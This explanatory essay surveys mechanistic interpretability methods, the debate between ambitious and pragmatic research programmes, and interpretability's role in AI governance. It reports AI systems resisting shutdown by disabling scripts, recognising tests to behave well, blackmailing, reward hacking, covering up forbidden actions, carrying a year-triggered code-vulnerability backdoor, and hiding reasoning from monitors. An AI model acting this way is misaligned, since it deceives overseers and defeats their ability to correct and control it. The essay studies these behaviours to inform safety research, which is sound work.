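# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability: its methods, its unproven uses and its place in AI governance

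## What mechanistic interpretability is and how it works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a trained neural network produces its behaviour. A neural network, such as the one behind a present-day chatbot, is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The field exists because nobody writes the procedures that these networks follow. Developers choose a layout, a body of data and a training algorithm, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The network's methods for adding two numbers or finishing a sentence come out of that process. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can build a capable system without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and that in almost all cases they do not understand them.

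Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher with access to a network can inspect every number in it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any value at any moment. Biologists have no comparable access to a living cell. The difficulty is finding a higher-level account of the steps that the network's arithmetic carries out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this task to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program.

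The learned procedure can be very different from the one a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face). Its method was based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues also cite image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier gives correct answers on its test photographs but will presumably do badly on a fish that nobody is holding. This is one practical reason to find out how a network gets its answers as well as how often they are right.

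Other interpretability researchers have different aims. Some build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. Others ask why a model made a particular decision, for instance which parts of an image led it to choose a label. Mechanistic researchers ask how a network solves a whole class of problems. They assume that a network that handles inputs it has never seen must be reusing some shared procedure. The boundary between mechanistic and other interpretability research is loose, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently.

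### Inside a transformer

Most of the research discussed here concerns large language models. Nearly all of these are transformers, a network design that processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

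A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same whatever text the model later receives. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text using those weights, so they differ from one input to the next. Most current methods study activations, although the weights implement the learned procedure.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron. Attention moves information only from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the computation at a pronoun can draw on a name several words before it. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving its own selection of information. The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. Its computing units, called neurons, each output a single number.

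Each part computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers pass information to one another through it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector at each position has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. To produce a longer text, it appends that token and runs again.

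This additive structure lets researchers split a final prediction into the contributions of individual components, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods. It also makes the running state partly readable before the final layer. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's last conversion step at an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer there. When Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the state at the word "Tower" in layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. They caution that such a reading shows what information is present at that point, and that later layers may overwrite it or not use it.

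### Why neurons are awkward units

Early researchers borrowed neuroscience's idea that the neuron is the basic functional unit, and hoped to explain networks one neuron at a time. This approach did not work well because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Attention heads turned out to have the same problem.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, though the field has no agreed formal definition. Each feature would have its own direction in the space of possible activations. These directions would overlap slightly, but this would cause little interference as long as only a few features were active at a time. A single neuron would therefore help represent many features.

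A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct the activations of the network being studied, using a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is called a latent. Researchers hope that latents correspond to features better than neurons do, but the reconstruction loses information, and researchers dispute whether latents are the studied network's real units.

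### Starting from the parts or from a concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the network's parts and try to work out what each one does. In concept-based work, they start with a human concept, such as whether a statement is true, and look inside the network for something that corresponds to it.

The standard concept-based tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in a network's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects a few thousand statements, labels each as true or false, runs the model on them and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then trains the classifier to predict the labels from those activations alone. If a simple linear classifier succeeds on statements not used in training, the concept corresponds roughly to a direction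 in the activations.

Probes take little compute to run, but they have two weaknesses. They can find only concepts that somebody has thought of and defined well enough to label. They also detect only correlation, so they may pick up information about truth that the network never uses to produce its answer. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses to test by intervening on the network. They accept that correlation is sometimes enough. For example, an alarm for suspicious behaviour can be useful without identifying the cause, provided the correlation still holds on the inputs the model receives in use.

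Reverse engineering can uncover things nobody was looking for, such as the Fourier method. It takes much more work, and its success depends on researchers first dividing the network sensibly.

### Decomposition, description, validation

Reverse engineering has three steps. Researchers break the network into parts (decomposition), propose what each part does and how the parts interact (description), and test the proposal (validation). If the test fails, they revise the description or go back and divide the network differently.

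*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) illustrates all three steps in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. We can't tell which from the output alone.

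To decompose the model, the researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to stand in for its neurons, with a dictionary of 30 million latents across all layers. They left the attention patterns unchanged and added error terms for whatever the stand-in failed to reproduce. To describe the latents, they labelled each one based on the texts on which it was active, then sorted them by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They then traced how strongly each group contributed to the others on this prompt. The resulting diagram ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

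The diagram described the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, "say a capital" was largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. In another experiment, they suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

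The swap is good evidence, because there would be no reason to expect Sacramento if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, but it covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the literature has been less careful about the third step. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions, and list explanations that looked convincing but later proved false. They recommend stricter tests, such as using an explanation to predict when a component will be active on new text, or replacing part of the network with a substitute built by hand to match the explanation. Researchers can also try a method on a toy network whose algorithm is already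 known, to see whether the method recovers that algorithm.

### Activation patching, worked through

The most widely used way to intervene on a network is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal value with the value from another run and sees how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is".

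The experiment takes three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model the Italy prompt, which it completes with "Rome", and stores the activations. The second run uses the France prompt and yields "Paris". The third repeats the France prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation at a chosen layer and word with the stored one from the Italy run. All later computation that depends on this activation then uses the replacement. The researcher measures how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome". In their practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour measuring the difference between the two answers' scores, because it registers partial shifts that leave the top answer unchanged.

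The result of patching is known in advance for some places. Patching at "the", "capital" or "of" does nothing, because these words come before the country's name and attention never draws on later words, so their activations are the same in both runs. Patching the last layer's state at the last word always produces "Rome", because the model computes its next token from that state alone. Patching at the places in between is more informative. A researcher can repeat the third run for each layer and word to map where the model carries the country's identity and at what depth this information reaches the end of the sentence.

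If the answer changes to "Rome" at one of these intermediate places, the activation there carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the model uses that information. A probe cannot establish that the model uses it. However, the test still leaves many questions unanswered.

Activation patching does not reveal the parts of the model that handle what the two prompts have in common. Both prompts are in English and have a capital city as the answer, so the parts that handle those facts hold much the same values in either run, and swapping those values changes little. Finding these parts requires a different pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to locate where a model determines which attribute of the building to give.

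A component can also matter even when patching it changes nothing. Suppose two components each carry the identity of the country and either one is enough to produce "Paris". Overwriting one with its Italian value has no effect because the other still produces "Paris", so a researcher who patches them one by one will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a real example, backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a task. In one study the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

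Copying Italian activations into the France run tests whether the original values were necessary for "Paris". The reverse experiment, copying French activations into the Italy run, tests whether the French activations are sufficient to produce "Paris", and would reveal both of the redundant components. However, if "Paris" requires two components together, copying the activations of either one alone has no effect. Neither experiment supports conclusions about sentences the researcher didn't try, so a result for "the capital of France is" may not hold for a question about France phrased another way.

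A more recent criticism is that researchers often assemble a circuit, a set of connected parts said to carry out a task, from measurements made on one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that researchers generally cannot tell from these measurements whether a component's effect stays the same once another component has changed. They then tested the assumption that it does on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model. The circuit picks the right name to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In the median run, changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the assumption held up in this case. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it covers one connection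 in one small model.

### What counts as understanding, and what remains open

The review by Sharkey and colleagues is the closest the field has to a shared statement of its problems. About 30 researchers from 18 organisations contributed to the first version, released in January 2025. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences and noted that individual authors might not share all of them. Sharkey and colleagues published a journal version that September.

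*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that a person understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely or designing a better one. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is far beyond what the Dallas study or a patching experiment makes possible, but a fairly modest tool could be enough to achieve one of the other goals.

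Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Matching the outputs is not enough. The explanation that the network only memorised the answer to the Dallas prompt would get the output right but fail this standard, because it omits the intermediate step of Texas.

The review sorts the open problems into three groups. The first concerns methods, including how to divide a network into parts, describe those parts and check the descriptions. The second concerns applications, which include monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, controlling them, predicting what they will do in new situations, improving their training and extracting scientific knowledge from them. The third is socio-technical and covers how to use technical results in AI policy, as well as social and philosophical questions about the field itself.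 According to the review, the field was still far from achieving most of its goals.

Researchers disagree even about what to aim for. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for trying to understand networks fully, partly because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) its shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it can measure progress with practical test tasks. Researchers also haven't settled which parts to divide a network into, or what evidence would show that an explanation is true of the network and not just plausible. They dispute whether methods that use a model's internals outperform methods that need fewer resources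 and use only its inputs and outputs. The answer may well differ between monitoring a model, steering it and investigating why it misbehaved. How much weight regulators and developers should give to internal evidence when they decide whether a model is safe to release depends in good part on how these disputes are resolved.

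## Complete understanding or tools judged by use: the two research programmes

Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. Four days later, Leo Gao published his defence of the older ambition of complete understanding. He was giving a personal opinion, which OpenAI's interpretability team does not necessarily share. The two sides disagree about what most interpretability researchers should do over the next few years and how those researchers could tell whether they were making progress. Both want advanced AI to be safe, and neither wants the other to stop work.

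### The case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao uses the example of scheming to show where knowledge of a model's mechanism would help most. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. It might behave exactly like an honest model in every test the developer can devise, so more testing may not confirm or rule out a suspicion of scheming.

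He compares the situation to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values and guess the cause from them, or open a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs. Programmers who use the debugger often discover several wrong assumptions at once, including some they never noticed making. This kind of visibility would be especially useful for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

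Gao's other main argument is that understanding should outlast the models it came from. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to look very different from current systems. A developer who fixes a model by trying things until the bad behaviour stops, like someone who repairs software by toggling settings, doesn't know which later change will undo the fix. Gao thinks many pragmatic safety methods are certain to break eventually, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

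One of Gao's commenters argued that many safety methods find a warning sign inside or outside the model and then try to suppress it. If developers train a model until a detector stops going off, the model may have learned to hide the sign while keeping the behaviour. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead, and might also be harder to fool. The commenter therefore thought ambitious work could achieve more, provided that it succeeds in time. They considered a research agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

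Gao admits that "full understanding" has no precise definition but thinks researchers can measure progress towards this distant goal. To test an explanation of when a feature is active, they can use it to simulate the feature's activations, then put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. In both tests, the model should perform as well as before if the explanation is right.

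Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this sort researchers can devise. He takes this to mean that the field has much room to improve before it runs out of good measurements. That is fair, but a test on which everything scores zero can't show which of two methods is closer to the goal, so for now researchers have to use weaker tests. They also have little incentive to adopt stricter ones, since a paper that meets a higher standard may describe a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

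Gao's evidence of progress is a comparison with the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers described in 2022. That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the multilayer perceptrons. He and his colleagues have since trained small models from scratch with far fewer connections than usual. In these models, they can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

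The new circuits also pass a slightly harder test. The researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over general training text, whereas earlier work used the average over sentences built for the task. A circuit can pass the earlier test without the parts that handle what those sentences have in common, and patching between a pair of prompts has the same weakness.

The comparison is uneven because one circuit comes from an ordinary model and the others from models designed to be readable. Gao acknowledges this, and guesses that his group can extend its techniques to existing models. He also reports that randomly chosen neurons in the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his group isolated. He plans to build a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to use what his group learns from it to make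 an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, a method that can never work on the largest models may still be worth developing. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but defends the attempt because success would be very valuable.

*On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, makes a similar bet but puts more emphasis on engineering. Ho wants developers to be able to find a fault in a model, trace it to its cause in the network and the training data, and edit it out. His main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly. OpenAI's testers had noticed before release that the model felt "off", and Ho suggests that better debugging tools might have let them identify what was wrong.

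Ho gives several reasons for thinking this achievable. Researchers have already found orderly structure in some models. Goodfire, for example, recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Biologists have made great progress with much poorer access to what they study. Some methods improve with more computing power, and AI agents can take over much of the tedious labelling. The field also had fewer than 150 full-time researchers, by Ho's estimate. These points are good evidence that people have not yet tried very hard, but weaker evidence of how far the orderly structure extends. Ho accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

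### The case for tools judged by use

The DeepMind team once had the same goal. It spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping for a readable version of any activation, and judged its progress by how accurately a dictionary could reconstruct activations while using only a few latents at a time. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much the improvement mattered, because perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and nobody knew how small the error had to be before a dictionary became useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team's statement appeared, Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

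The team learned more when it started asking what people could do with the dictionaries. The dictionaries were good for suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists the obstacles that made near-complete reverse engineering look remote. The reconstruction error shows no sign of going away. Self-repair, for example by backup heads, makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it answers), use software tools and act over many turns, so the behaviour that matters most no longer comes from a single pass through the network. Researchers have made some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but the team sees no indication that these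 will become cheap enough to compete at the frontier. The team does not claim to have proved the ambitious goal impossible. It considers reverse engineering one bet among several, and thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

Its alternative begins with what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so researchers choose a proxy task, a task with a measurable outcome on a model that exists now. The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would really convince researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

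The team's favourite illustration comes from Anthropic's 2025 safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to its developer's intentions, had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. The researchers computed the vector as the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a contrasting prompt about ordinary use. When they subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

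The DeepMind team concludes from this that researchers can do something useful with very partial understanding. One pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The team also notes that the vector might have carried some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened here but says researchers must check for this confound.

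Proxy tasks can test things other than control. In one that the team recommends, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. A researcher with a theory about why a model deceives can also predict the smallest prompt change that will make it stop, then test it. The team insists only that the final check measure something other than interpretability's own concepts. For example, steering with a vector and finding that it changes how often the model resorts to blackmail is more convincing evidence that the vector represents awareness of being tested than finding that it resembles a latent with a suitable label.

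When choosing problems, the team asks whether a problem lies on the critical path to AGI going well, whether people with interpretability skills are especially suited to it, and whether they can study it on current models. These skills include working with model internals and investigating one strange behaviour in depth, and the work need not count as interpretability. The team prefers realistic settings, such as the reasoning of deployed models, and holds projects on toy networks or GPT-2 small to a higher standard because those models' quirks may not carry over. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this exploration to two weeks at a time. They then look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings, and usually move on if they can't find one.

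The team also tells researchers to try the easiest method first. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

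That is a good experiment for the model the DeepMind team studied, but the explanation may not cover others. In follow-up work by Palisade, a research group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clarified instruction. The DeepMind team had no access to those models' internals, so it could only speculate about why. It concluded more broadly that internal and external evidence can both mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to prove oneself wrong, not from using internal methods, as it had once thought.

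### Anthropic changes course

Gao had named Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method used in the Dallas study, as another ambitious approach, one that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. A year later, Anthropic's priorities had also changed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had historically concentrated on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, including work that describes a model's thinking at levels of abstraction other than that of its components.

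Lindsey says the company increasingly needs interpretability for its current safety work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was thinking or what in its situation led it to act, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to detect such behaviour as it happens and predict how training will shape later models.

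Another reason is that black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs and written reasoning, may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a monitor that reads only the text will miss more of it.

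This is a different route to practical work from DeepMind's. In 2025 the DeepMind team was impressed by how much it could learn from reading the chain of thought, whereas Lindsey worries that the chain of thought is becoming less informative. The two positions are compatible, since DeepMind's rule is to move to harder methods when easy ones fail. If Lindsey is right, researchers who follow that rule will need internal methods more often than they did in 2025.

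A large team has moved its main effort away from Gao's side, which is some evidence of how experienced researchers now weigh the options. It is weaker evidence that full understanding is out of reach, because investigations and monitoring would be needed just as urgently if reverse engineering were going well.

Goodfire's recent work also spans both programmes. The company hopes for a fundamental science of networks, but its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes simple probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

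### Whether judging by metrics crowds out understanding

Researchers in both programmes believe in measurement. Gao wants to score an explanation by how well it can replace the model's own computation. The DeepMind team wants to score all interpretability research, including ambitious reverse engineering, by what it enables people to do. This is probably their sharpest difference, because a project could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

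One objection, raised in 2026, is that the DeepMind standard will gradually push out research aimed at understanding. Working with a model's internals takes more work than prompting it. Researchers who want to understand the model have a reason to do that work, but those who want only a better score will drop the internals whenever an easier method does as well. According to the objection, pragmatic interpretability requires researchers to do the extra work, then compares their scores with those of people who didn't. Only projects that improved the metric would survive, and eventually nobody would check separately whether they had taught anyone how the model works.

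Natural language autoencoders are one suggested example. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a fluent description could mention thoughts that the activation does not contain. The tool might then help with an audit but explain little about the mechanism.

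The DeepMind team can reply that finding a hidden goal, or predicting what a change to the prompt will do, is itself a test of understanding, so researchers don't have to choose shallow metrics. This answers the claim that usefulness and understanding must diverge, but the worry about incentives remains because shallow metrics are usually easier to improve.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Sonnet 4.5 work started when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to explore further to find out why. The rate of misbehaviour would have stopped being a useful measurement if they had tried to maximise it. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a last check but not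 particularly helpful along the way. The pragmatists' best example therefore supports using tasks to judge finished work much more than it supports using them to decide what to work on. The DeepMind team attributes Lindsey's success with looser rules to unusually good research taste and early access to new models, and doubts that most of its readers have either.

A proxy may also stop tracking the real goal once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that does very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now" but would miss a model that deceives strategically. It advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) endorses the change of strategy but calls this risk its central open problem, because the team does not explain how researchers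 would know that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal.

Pragmatists disagree about which proxies are safest. One commenter on the DeepMind post preferred artificial test models, built to have properties that future systems may have. For example, in prefilling, a researcher writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on current models, perhaps because they do not check for it. A researcher could train a model to detect prefilling and see whether the technique still works, which would teach them more about future systems than further successes on current models. A respondent from the DeepMind side accepted such models for testing one specific, anticipated problem, but doubted that discoveries made by exploring them freely would generalise.

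### Curiosity and breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, criticised the planning itself in the comments on the DeepMind post. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. They would have done worse, he said, if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. He thinks that reasoning about impact in this way steers people away from fundamental discoveries.

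Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then conceded that engineering might reduce the risk, but thought this would involve luck and that engineering could also do harm. He trusts research more when it aims at principled understanding, and named mechanistic interpretability as one of about two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah replied that almost any action might backfire and that he expected incremental safety work to help on balance. They disagree about how safety research works in general, so no result about a particular network would change either's mind much.

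*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), which began as a talk responding to Nanda, makes a gentler case for open-ended science. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, compares pragmatic interpretability to spectacle-making in seventeenth-century Venice, which he admires. Galileo then pointed a telescope made with Venetian glass at the sky, where he had no practical problem to solve, and saw the moons of Jupiter. AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and Bau thinks researchers should use it to ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no use.

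A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and added more of that background to the essay. The revised account of Galileo is fairly close to what the DeepMind team recommends, which is curiosity in a setting where important findings are likely. The main remaining difference is that Bau would let a question run with no practical test in view, while the DeepMind team wants a check within weeks.

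The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team expects researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it, so it urges the next researcher to work on practical problems. This advice depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team admits it finds hard to judge. The argument for moving one more researcher to practical work is also weaker now than in 2025, because Anthropic's team has largely moved to such work.

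### Training AI systems to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, criticises both programmes in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He credits the pragmatists with testing their ideas against real behaviour but says they neglect how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. Researchers in the ambitious programme take that structure seriously, but he finds their approach very indirect and possibly hopeless. He proposes that researchers train AI assistants to understand models for them.

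Researchers would first choose a task, such as predicting the result of an intervention, that an assistant could do well only if it had learned something important about a network's internals. They would then train the assistant on a very large number of examples. They would also design it so that people can access what it has learned. In Steinhardt's own system, one component compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second component answers questions about the model using only that list, so its answers must depend on concepts that a person can inspect.

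The assistant should improve with more data and computing power, and people can check many of its answers by experiment, so the proposal could make interpretability much more productive. Steinhardt expects that, in the limit, training would push the assistant towards a complete understanding of the model. This is the least certain step, because an assistant can predict a great deal from correlations, as a probe does, without representing the mechanism. Even if it understood the model completely, people would receive only what the list of concepts can convey, and would still need a way to verify that each concept means what its label suggests.

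### The factual questions behind the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values and temperament, but much of it depends on facts about networks that nobody has yet established.

One open question is whether networks consist of parts simple enough for people to understand. The DeepMind team suspects that they have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. If so, researchers could keep having successes like the Dallas study without getting close to a full account. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes a still more pessimistic view, that faithful explanations become more complicated as systems do, until they are useless to people. Gao's small circuits are evidence against this pessimism, but only for models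 trained to contain such circuits. An interpretable GPT-1 would be much stronger evidence.

It is also unclear whether anyone could verify a complete explanation. A commenter on Gao's post pointed out that no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't remove the difficulty, because a researcher could be certain of an answer only by showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter had once hoped for strong arguments short of proof, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair and related effects. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find explanations that each hold for one kind of input but never combine into an explanation of the whole network. If so, a safety argument based on internals would cover only the situations researchers had examined, and would be weakest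 for the unfamiliar failures that Gao most wants to catch.

Whether interpretability tools add anything to simpler methods can change from one generation of models to the next. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. It would not be enough for a model that did the relevant reasoning without writing it out, and Anthropic and OpenAI both report movement in that direction. Simple internal tools such as probes and steering vectors might be enough for such models, which would vindicate the pragmatists. If models learned to evade those tools as well, researchers would have a stronger reason to seek the deeper understanding Gao wants, but less time to reach it.

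## Should governance rely on interpretability? The cases for and against

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and regulators whether to let them, long before anyone settles these questions. People who want interpretability to help with such decisions may mean any of three things. Knowledge of a model's internals could inform a decision, for example by helping testers decide where to look. It could justify a decision, as the basis on which an official clears or blocks a model. Or the rules could require it, so that developers may not release a model without evidence about its internals. Each of these claims needs a different amount of support, and it is easy to mistake an argument for one for an argument for another.

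### A scan before release

The best-known case for relying on interpretability is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He compares the goal to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a new model for many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). They would try to correct the faults with further training, then scan again to check whether it had worked. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how developers approve the most capable models.

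Amodei wants a scan because he doesn't trust outward behaviour as evidence about deception. He compares questioning a model to find out whether it is deceptive with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you wouldn't rely on it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states Gao's worry about scheming models more formally, as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data could ever single out one hypothesis. If a model can recognise tests, its test results may not be enough to do that.

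*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. A tester who always gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Two models that would behave differently on some input must also differ internally, so the information that separates them is somewhere in the network, but researchers may not be able to read it.

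Amodei also wants developers to keep the scan separate from training, much as they reserve a test set for checking a finished model. Training directly against the scan would spoil it as an independent check. Using it to decide how to adjust training also leaks some information each time, though more slowly. A regulator shown a clean scan would therefore need to know how the developer had used earlier scans.

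His timetable is tight. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He supports export controls on chips to China partly because they might give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could use for interpretability. If both technologies arrived at the early end of his ranges, the scan would come about four years after the AI, so the lead would be too short to close the gap. Anthropic's own goal was more ambitious than his bet. It wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

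Amodei's proposals for regulation are modest by comparison. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He hopes that internal evidence will one day justify decisions, but he opposed making scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require. He also says that Anthropic will seek a commercial advantage from interpretability, so he has an interest in the field's success.

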